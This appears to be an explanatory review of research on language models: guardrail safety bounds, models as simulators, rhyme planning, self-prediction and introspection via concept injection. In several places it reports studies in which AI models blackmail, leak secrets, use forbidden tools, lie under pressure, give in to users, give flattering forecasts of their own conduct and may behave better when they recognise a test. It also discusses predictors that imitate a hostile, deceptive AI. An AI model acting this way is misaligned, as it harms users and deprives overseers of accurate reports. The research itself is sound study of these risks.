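Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

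The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C has a limit and does not establish how large C and R are. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

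Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Mistakes in neural networks often have a common cause. If one predictor in a hundred had a flaw that made it rate every gently worded reply as harmless, that one flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be 1%. They accept that their estimate of R can fail if dangerous errors follow directions in which predictors vary widely without doing worse in training.

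They argue that C is small because training never rewards predictors for the consequences of their forecasts, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous ones. This is also part of their reply to the objection that a system with its own goals might arise inside the predictor by accident. Such a system would still need a rare pattern of coordinated errors, whatever produced them. But training might favour that pattern for some unrelated reason. If it raised the share of dangerous predictors from one in a billion to one in ten, C would be 100 million and the bound would provide little reassurance. Researchers can't currently calculate C or R directly. They could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

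The bound also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, not by what is true. If the records contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that perfectly matches the ideal reasoner will miss it too. Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail, since the risks from many individually acceptable forecasts could add up to an unacceptable one. They also assume that nobody has selected the records to produce a harmful result. The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes or several predictors that influence one another.

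Another objection is that a predictor's answers might not match what it represents internally. Bengio and colleagues reply that a second component, the "explainer", proposes statements that might account for an answer. The predictor must assign each statement a probability, and these probabilities affect the answer. A misleading explanation should therefore conflict with the predictor's other estimates, and training should penalise it. They concede that this check covers only what the system can put into words.

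Readers who doubt that C is small can rely on a weaker result that requires no assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the ideal reasoner and become as safe as that reasoner would be behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't show that a predictor is safe if its training stopped before that point.

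## Language models that continue text in which they appear

A language model also changes what it has to predict, because each word it produces becomes part of the text it continues. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and repeating these steps produces a rollout made of words.

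Suppose the text so far is "The robot reached the bridge and", and the model gives "stopped" a probability of 0.5, "crossed" 0.3 and "turned" 0.2. If the software picks "crossed", the model computes new probabilities, and "safely" might get 0.4. The continuation "crossed safely" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. In another run from the same opening, the robot may go home. Each sample follows one branch. With two plausible tokens at every step, there are over a million plausible continuations of twenty tokens.

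### A tree of possible texts

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) calls such models "multiverse generators". It compares their branches to those in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. This is only an analogy, since the software computes just the branches it samples.

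The branches differ partly because the same situation can develop in several ways, which Reynolds and McDonell call dynamic multiplicity. A text also leaves much about the present situation open, which they call interpretational multiplicity. For example, a story's mysterious mentor may turn out to have been good all along in some continuations and evil in others. The delivery robot's rollouts with and without a headwind also show interpretational multiplicity.

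Reynolds and McDonell built a writing tool around this idea, using OpenAI's GPT-3. It displays alternative continuations as a tree. The writer can continue any of them, edit or move passages, and join separate branches so that different events lead to the same outcome. Branching at fixed intervals works badly, because at some points the model gives one token a probability above 0.99 and any alternative would be incoherent. The tool can instead sample different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would follow all three continuations of the robot sentence, but usually only one continuation where a single token had a probability of 0.99. Five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with the tool, but generating text was much easier than editing it, which encouraged them to be passive.

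One reader objected that the description fits any program that repeatedly chooses among weighted options. A chess engine, for example, scores the possible moves, the scores can serve as probabilities, and the possible games form an enormous tree. The objection is correct about branching. Interpretational multiplicity isn't unique to language models either, because a poker program has to allow for cards it can't see. Language models differ in that their branches can be about anything people write about, including language models. Whether a model looks ahead depends on how it arrives at its probabilities, which the tree doesn't show.

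### Simulating an author or a world

A related view treats a language model as a simulator. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in 2023 that a model can play many different characters. In Douglas and colleagues' summary, the model simulates a weighted mixture of all the characters who might have produced the text so far. On this view, if a model writes "I will turn back at the bridge", the sentence predicts the actions of a character who may have little in common with the model.

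Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a capable model has to simulate an author's surroundings as well as the author, because what people write depends on their circumstances. They treat a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what the world is like. Suppose a prompt includes the news that a researcher has moved away from the San Francisco area. If the model has little other information about the researcher, it may infer a return home to family. If it has information that the researcher grew up in the area, it may infer an earthquake instead.

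The text a model predicts may not be the best it could write. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that this was a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote that the report presented one. Real documents with and without that attribution would probably differ in the same way.

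The simulator view best fits base models, those trained only to predict text. Further training as a named assistant makes some continuations far more likely than others. Hubinger and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis and list others, including that a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that produces one token at a time could still prepare for later ones. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation. When writing a rhyme, a model that improvised would select a suitable word only when it reached the end of the line, while one that planned would represent the word earlier, and that representation would influence the words leading up to it.

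The best-known test is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that patterns of internal activity for possible last words, including "rabbit", were active before the model started the second line, although they had set out to show that it improvised. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

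The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. The changes affected earlier words too. Without "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote of "a powerful habit". But the researchers found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some plans.

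In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured a model's average internal activity at the end of lines with each of two rhyme sounds, then added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards a different sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the steering changed words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

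Maar and colleagues then tested whether the middle of a line leads towards its rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had each model complete what was left. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing in the remaining text showed that it came from a poem with that rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports weaker results for the Qwen3 family. Changing the rhyme patterns at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but there was little sign that those patterns shaped the words in between. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so differences in method may partly explain the disagreement. The 2026 experiment altered only the rhyme patterns found by an automatic search, which missed a fair number of others.

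What a researcher counts as a plan also matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) points out that a probe may be able to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at a place where that state doesn't affect the rhyme. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to replace it and get a different rhyme, much as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban.

A language model's plans are unusually easy to detect when it writes rhymes. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) attributes this to the large amount of poetry and nursery rhyme on the web, which leads models to develop distinct internal patterns for rhyming sounds. A search found no equally distinct patterns for computer code or cooking, so the same test can't locate plans in those domains. Models may still plan programs or recipes in a form that is harder to find.

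### Why training on the next word prepares for later ones

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token, but some of what it computes becomes useful later. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify three causes. Some computations help predict the next token and happen to be useful again. Others develop because a model can use its internal state from earlier positions, so training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce a later error, which researchers call pre-caching. The third cause is that a model uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful in one place also runs in places that don't need it.

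Rofin and colleagues tested the importance of pre-caching by training small models on children's stories while blocking the training signal from later errors to earlier positions. The final prediction error, or loss, was 3.29 with the signal blocked and 2.53 with ordinary training. Blocking the signal therefore lowered the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token from about 8% to 4%. The blocked models represented simple grammar about as well as the others, so pre-caching seems to matter for more complex properties of a text.

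Another model, which learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, represented the contents of squares that made no difference to the next legal moves, though less accurately than squares that did. Rofin and colleagues traced the representation of irrelevant squares to pre-caching and shared weights, and the difference in accuracy to the direct training signal. A world model that develops this way will be most accurate about whatever affects the next token.

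A model can prepare for later tokens without planning. Rofin and colleagues examined which internal features of Google's Gemma 2 helped a simple predictor guess tokens several places ahead. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than features that mainly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues conclude that this kind of look-ahead arises because nearby tokens depend on similar information. For example, knowing that a passage is about cooking helps to predict both the next word and the fifth. Being able to predict a later word from a model's internal state is therefore weak evidence of planning. The rhyme experiments provide stronger evidence, because changing the model's internal state changed the ending.

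Pre-caching also gives a model no incentive to steer towards an ending that is easy to predict, because the later tokens in a training text are fixed. The model can prepare for them but can't change them. Reinforcement learning removes this protection because the model produces the later tokens itself, as the terminal agents did when they issued useless commands with predictable output.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

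When a model generates text, it soon has to continue its own words. If it treats them like anyone else's, it makes the mistake that Ortega and colleagues illustrate with a prize in one box and a frog in the other. When the expert, who knows where the prize is, opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1, given that the expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

In the formula, the 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is in box 2. The prize is equally likely to be in either box beforehand. A model that picks box 1 at random and applies the same formula to its own choice becomes certain that the prize is there, although the correct probability is 0.5.

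The repair is to treat the choice as an intervention. The model's random pick was equally likely wherever the prize was, so the chances for the expert drop out of the formula:

P(prize in 1, given do(open 1)) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½

Evidence from the world doesn't always correct the mistake quickly. Another of Ortega and colleagues' examples has five levers. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned from this expert, but doesn't know which lever is best, starts by pulling lever 3. The table gives the probability it should then assign, under each rule, to lever 3 being the best.

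| What has happened | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| The model has chosen lever 3 | 60% | 20% |
| Lever 3 has paid out | 82% | 43% |
| Lever 3 has failed to pay out | 33% | 8% |

A model that treats its own pull as evidence rates lever 3 more highly after pulling it and losing than before pulling it. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty pulls without interventions and three with them. In two of the runs without interventions, the model settled on a wrong lever. In one of these, it pulled that lever 19 times and won only five of the twenty pulls. With interventions, the model moved towards the best lever in all three runs.

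Douglas and colleagues describe a conversation in which a language model guesses the name of a research paper's author. People who write down an author's name usually know who the author was, so once the guess is in the text, the model may continue as though someone informed had supplied it, and go on defending it. This could account for some of the false statements that language models make, though nobody has established how many. The effect should be small when the prompt already contains the relevant facts, because a guess then adds little.

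*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how strongly an agent's choice can depend on one sentence in its reasoning. The researchers interrupted an agent choosing a move on a grid and added a sentence saying that, on a second look, its second-favourite move was correct. The sentence switched the agent's preference every time if the agent had given its favourite move less than 70% probability, and in 62.5% of cases if it had given that move 95% or more. The researchers wrote the sentence themselves, so this isn't a direct test of how the agent treats its own words. A model is also often right to rely on what it has written. If it has worked out that 17 × 6 = 102, it can use 102 in the next step, but it would be wrong to treat a guess as evidence of facts it never had.

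To avoid this, a model has to distinguish its own words from other people's, since the same sentence should count differently depending on who produced it. The marks that Tran found on models' own messages could help, but a model may have such a mark without using it this way. Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train the distinction. The model makes a choice, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals the right one. Training moves the model towards the expert's choice, but the exercise continues from the model's own choice. The model therefore learns from cases in which its own choices carry no inside information. This requires an expert who is available throughout training, because a fixed set of records doesn't show what would have happened after the model departed from what the expert did.

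Further training on a model's own attempts doesn't need an expert. Douglas and colleagues tried this with a small model and a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five varied. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, so the model learned that the lock opens soon after a player sets the last few switches. The researchers then trained it on its own games, marking each one a failure if the lock stayed shut. The model became less overconfident, and the mismatch between its predicted and actual chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero is a perfect match. It opened the lock about as often as it had earlier (17% of the time, compared with 16% before).

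Douglas and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, a common way to turn a base model into an assistant, helps for the same reason. They tested the idea only in simple games, and it depends on an outside signal that shows which attempts failed. Ortega and colleagues expect a model to become more confident in its own mistakes if developers add its writing to its next training set as though people had written it.

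### Asking for text from the future

A predictor also has to allow for text written by other AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues noticed this when GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer".

Hubinger and colleagues were interested in using predictors to speed up research, for example by giving a model the heading of a paper dated 2050 and letting it write the rest. But the model was trained only on text from the past, so it may write what someone today would publish under a false date. In informal tests, a version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles to be fake if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The results were erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when the date was changed to 2100. That model is now old. Hubinger and colleagues think developers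 could train a model to make real forecasts, for example by showing it documents in date order or labelling each one with its date.

A model that did predict the future would have to consider who could have written the text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would probably have been human, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a program. In general, the more impressive the text a prompt calls for, the more likely an AI wrote it.

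Suppose a prompt presents a complete method for keeping superhuman AI safe, dated next year. The model assigns a 10% chance that an AI able to write such a paper will exist by then, and a 50% chance that this AI would publish one. If there is no such AI, people have a 0.5% chance of producing the paper in time. Overall, there is a 5% chance that an AI writes the paper and a 0.45% chance that people write it alone. Given that the paper exists, there is a 92% chance that an AI wrote it. If the prompt instead presented a modest advance that people had a 40% chance of making, the figure would be 12%.

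Predicting text by an AI is dangerous if the model predicts a hostile one, because it might then write what a hostile AI would write, such as a false solution designed to mislead readers. This can happen even if the model is less capable than the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a person whose advice nobody should trust because they are doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence. The training data doesn't have to contain text by such an AI, as long as the model can infer that one might exist.

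Most of the remedies that Hubinger and colleagues consider are partial. A prompt could mention events that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, but a deceptive AI might already exist and have faked the evidence. Training only on older text reduces that possibility but sacrifices useful data. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training set and hope the model learns to predict only human authors, but a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. The simplest suggestion is to ask the model only for what people could plausibly produce. Hubinger and colleagues concede that, without some such remedy, the method is safe only if the future it predicts was likely to be safe anyway.

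Hubinger and colleagues hoped to avoid having a model continue text as an AI, which is in one sense what developers have chat assistants do. But further training also specifies which AI the model should write as, so it doesn't have to infer its character from the prompt alone. The argument is therefore strongest for base models, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether assistants trained on human feedback still work as predictors.

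The most likely author of a text may even be the model itself. Software constantly feeds a model's own text back to it, and a model that recognised the text as its own could conclude that it was predicting its own next words. Any continuation would then be a fixed point, meaning that predicting it would make it correct. Hubinger and colleagues think this would be a problem only if a model were better at recognising its own text than at writing text that passes for someone else's. They suspect that recognition is easier, because some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce. Models can take their own situation into account, and researchers have seen some of them reason about how training would change them.

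Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model to ignore where the text came from and predict what would follow if the text appeared on the internet. This would make the prediction task well defined. But if the text contained one of the model's own guesses, the model would treat the guess as if an informed person had written it, which is the mistake Ortega and colleagues describe with the two boxes.

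## Language models asked what they would do

Researchers can check whether a language model can predict its own behaviour by asking what it would do in some situation, then putting it in that situation. A correct prediction does not by itself show self-knowledge, since anyone could predict that a chat assistant will answer a greeting politely. A better test compares the model's predictions with those of an outside predictor that has the same evidence about the model. If the model's predictions are more accurate, it may have privileged access to information about itself.

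### Forecasting one property of an answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models' forecasts of their own answers with the answers they gave. In one example, the model was shown "Near the summits of Mount" and had to state the second character of the continuation it would give. If it continued the bare prompt with "Fuji", the right forecast was "u". Other questions asked whether the model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour making money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

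Untrained models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first.

| Model being forecast | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
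| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues then further trained the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself, this time to change its behaviour. They used 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts and included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where the model's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

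This was the first strong evidence that a language model could predict its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model. But the advantage disappeared on a question of more practical interest, whether a model would change its answer when a user hinted at another one or asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this for itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it for Llama with 76.5%.

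### Every model is most similar to itself

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, proposed resemblance as a possible explanation of Binder and colleagues' result. Suppose developers train the same model twice from different random starting points. If one of the two models can forecast the other as well as it forecasts itself, its advantage over an unrelated model comes from its similarity to the model being forecast.

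Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including near twins, on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability, and by how much. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities only weakly, with no correlation above 0.25, and matched a near twin's probabilities about as well. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. They did not train any model to predict itself, so they did not repeat the earlier test. A stricter version of that test would use a near twin as the outside predictor.

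The two results are compatible. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model forecasts its answer by computing it internally and then extracting the property in question. A model that did this would be best at forecasting itself and nearly as good at forecasting a twin. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this process would involve privileged access, but point out that it wouldn't require the model to represent its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because the predictor and the model it predicts then have the same learned concepts, and that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

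Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own internal workings did so better than a different model trained to explain them, even when the other model was more capable. But a model was also better at explaining models that resembled it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an experiment on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks a model's tokens. Models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated that of other models.

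*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour, using unexpected answers that models gave to real user prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They trained models to predict whether such a change to a prompt would alter their behaviour. Training improved the predictions, but Qwen3 8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour as well as Llama predicted its own, and vice versa. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

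The best evidence on the other side comes from explanations that models give for their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each model's judgement of a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, that had reached the same judgement. That advantage could still come from similarity, since two models can agree on one patient for different reasons.

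Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the predicting models. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

### Forecasting conduct across many situations

People who ask a model what it would do usually want to know about its general conduct, not the second letter of its answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of this kind on nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The nine behaviours they measured were:

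- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and jobs
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- choosing an exam answer that the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules while serving a customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat

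The researchers measured how often each model did these things under different conditions, such as exam subjects. They scored a forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, so a forecast scored well if it was higher for the conditions in which the behaviour was more common. Suppose a model gives up correct answers 10% of the time in law, 30% in history and 50% in chemistry. A forecast of 0%, 20% and 40% has a perfect correlation of 1, although every figure is too low. A forecast of 0% for all three gets a score of zero. The table gives the average scores.

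| What the forecaster received | Model forecasting itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Outside analyst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | – |
| The model's own record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | – |

The analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which was told whose record it was reading. It may simply have been better than some of the models at interpreting records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had six of the models read their own records and one another's. The average score was 0.24 for their own and 0.25 for the others', so the models gained nothing on average from reading about themselves.

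With the exact test questions, asking about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as asking about the model itself. The average of the other models' forecasts about themselves was a better predictor still (0.35). A model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned how AI assistants tend to behave, probably from text about them, and give much the same description when asked about themselves.

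A model's forecasts from the exact questions may reflect a little self-knowledge. They still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour after the researchers allowed for how other models behaved, though some of this could come from reading the questions carefully. The larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no detectable improvement in forecasting themselves from a description, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small one.

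Models made more flattering forecasts about themselves than about AI agents in general. For harmful behaviours, the rates they gave themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. For the use of forbidden tools, all the models gave themselves the same near-zero rate in every condition, so their forecasts could not be used to tell the conditions apart.

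### Why long tasks are harder to forecast

A model can compute the next word of its answer in a single pass through its network, so a forecast made in one pass might use the same computation. Writing a story takes hundreds of passes. Binder and colleagues' models did no better than guessing when they had to forecast the main character's name in a story they would write, the tone of a film review or the length of a response. To forecast the name using the same computation that produces it, a model would first have to write much of the story internally. Any program that tries to get its answer early by simulating its own run faces this difficulty.

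A model could write a draft and read the hero's name from it, but software picks tokens at random, so the next story might have a different hero. Errors also accumulate. If a model had a 95% chance of correctly forecasting each of twenty steps, and the errors were independent, it would forecast the whole sequence correctly only 36% of the time.

Much of what happens in tasks with users and tools depends on those users and tools. A model asked whether it will break the airline's rules is shown the start of the exchange but not how hard the customer will push. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, forecasts from the exact questions scored between 0.20 and 0.43 on the five tests with short exchanges, and between 0.06 and 0.22 on the four with long ones. The models' forecasts of whether they would break the airline's rules scored 0.11, although this behaviour was among those that varied most from model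 to model and self-knowledge would therefore have been especially useful.

Models also have trouble predicting how often they will behave in a certain way. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents how often a model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. A model could learn this rate as a fact about itself, but it couldn't work out the rate by computing one answer.

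### Describing what training has taught

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that developers have just trained into them. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models could then state that their code was insecure, even though this training had only shown them examples of such code. Song and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, suggest another explanation, that the models' original training data already linked such code with people's descriptions of it.

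That explanation wouldn't work for preferences chosen at random. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. For example, a model might learn to weight a flat's size three times as heavily as its distance from work. The models reported these weights accurately, and the study had strong controls against guessing them from the question. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model may have stored the weights as facts about itself during training rather than observed them while deciding.

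Models are worse at predicting their own choices when nobody has trained a preference into them. Using the Situational Awareness Dataset, researchers asked models which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and all of them did only slightly better than chance.

Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour being described. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily they agreed with statements. Gemma's behaviour changed very little, and the correlation between its forecasts and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. Other models changed more, so part of what they had learned was out of date by the end of training. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but this process would only settle if a round of training eventually left the behaviour unchanged. The training also did little to improve forecasts of other behaviours.

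In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce this problem. They used records of a model's original behaviour to train it to state whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer, while penalising changes in the answers themselves. The model's behaviour still shifted a little. When its old and new behaviour required different statements, the trained model's statement matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request. Without the penalty, the statements matched the old behaviour better.

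Guo and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity at many points. Changes that affected its answer tended to affect its statement in the same way (a correlation of 0.89). This correlation is better evidence than accuracy alone that a self-description depends on the processes that produce the behaviour. It also supports Binder and colleagues' finding that forecasts can follow a change in behaviour. But it doesn't show that the model has more information than a similar outsider, and training on records from a different model with similar behaviour could produce the same effect.

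### Forecasting success

To forecast whether it will succeed, a model must predict both what it will do and whether that will be correct. Even if it predicted its next answer perfectly, it could still misjudge whether that answer was right.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

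The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a failure. They chose tasks that each model had a 50% chance of solving, so a contract was worth nothing on average. A model that put its chance at 70% would expect to earn 40 cents. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money. It became more cautious, though it was still overconfident and no better at identifying which tasks it could solve.

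Working on a task didn't reliably correct the estimates either. On longer programming tasks, every Claude Sonnet model in the study became more overconfident as it worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found large errors even after agents had finished. In the worst case, a Gemini model estimated that it had succeeded 77% of the time, but it had succeeded only 22% of the time.

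The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced. The later models that Variengien questioned made the opposite error on a different question, underestimating their scores on a scale of general ability. Current models may therefore not be overconfident by the same amount, or at all.

### Relying on a model's word

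Suppose a company asks a model whether it would ever delete a customer's files without permission, and the model says no. Blandfort and Pawar's evidence suggests that this answer mostly reflects how AI assistants are expected to behave, with some flattery added. The model may have no better information about itself, so it need not be lying.

The company would learn more by giving the model many realistic chances to delete files and counting how often it does so. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The company should also repeat the trials after any further training, even if the model's description of itself hasn't changed.

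If it can't run such trials, it could look at how other models behave. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's own behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, more than twice the score of the best self-forecasts. But for breaking the airline's rules, the correlation was −0.09, so other models are a poor guide where models differ most. Asking what a capable AI agent would do, without mentioning the model itself, takes less work and removes much of the flattery.

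A model's explanation of something it has already done deserves more weight than a general promise, because explanations helped outsiders predict the behaviour of every model that Mayne and colleagues tested. When a model estimates its own chance of success, the company can compare its past estimates with its results on similar tasks. If the model succeeded at only half of the jobs it rated at 80%, the company should plan on 50%.

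## Language models asked to report their internal states

Researchers can check a model's forecast of its own behaviour by watching what the model does, but a claim about its internal state, such as that it is thinking about bread, is harder to check. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model could give a convincing description whatever was happening inside it.

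In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by putting a known state into a model and then asking the model about it. This method is called concept injection, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to "targeted digital neurosurgery".

### Injecting a concept

A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the numbers just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. If the list had only three numbers, and they were (4, 1, 3) for bread and (1, 1, 2) on average for other words, the pattern for bread would be (3, 0, 1).

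The model was then told, in a prompt that had nothing to do with bread, that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it. It was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model read the question and answered it, software multiplied the pattern by a chosen strength and added the result to the activity in one layer of the network. At a strength of 2, activity of (0, 2, 5) would become (6, 2, 7). The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so the model could not tell from the prompt whether there was one.

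*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counts a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models that Lindsey tested reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

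The failures varied with the strength of the injection. The model usually reported nothing when the injection was weak, but when it was too strong, the concept dominated the answer. For example, a model with "dust" injected described a speck of dust as though it could see one. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything, yet the concept still appeared in its answer. With "ocean" injected, it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

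To test whether an injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. When a new prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

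The results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

### Disowning words

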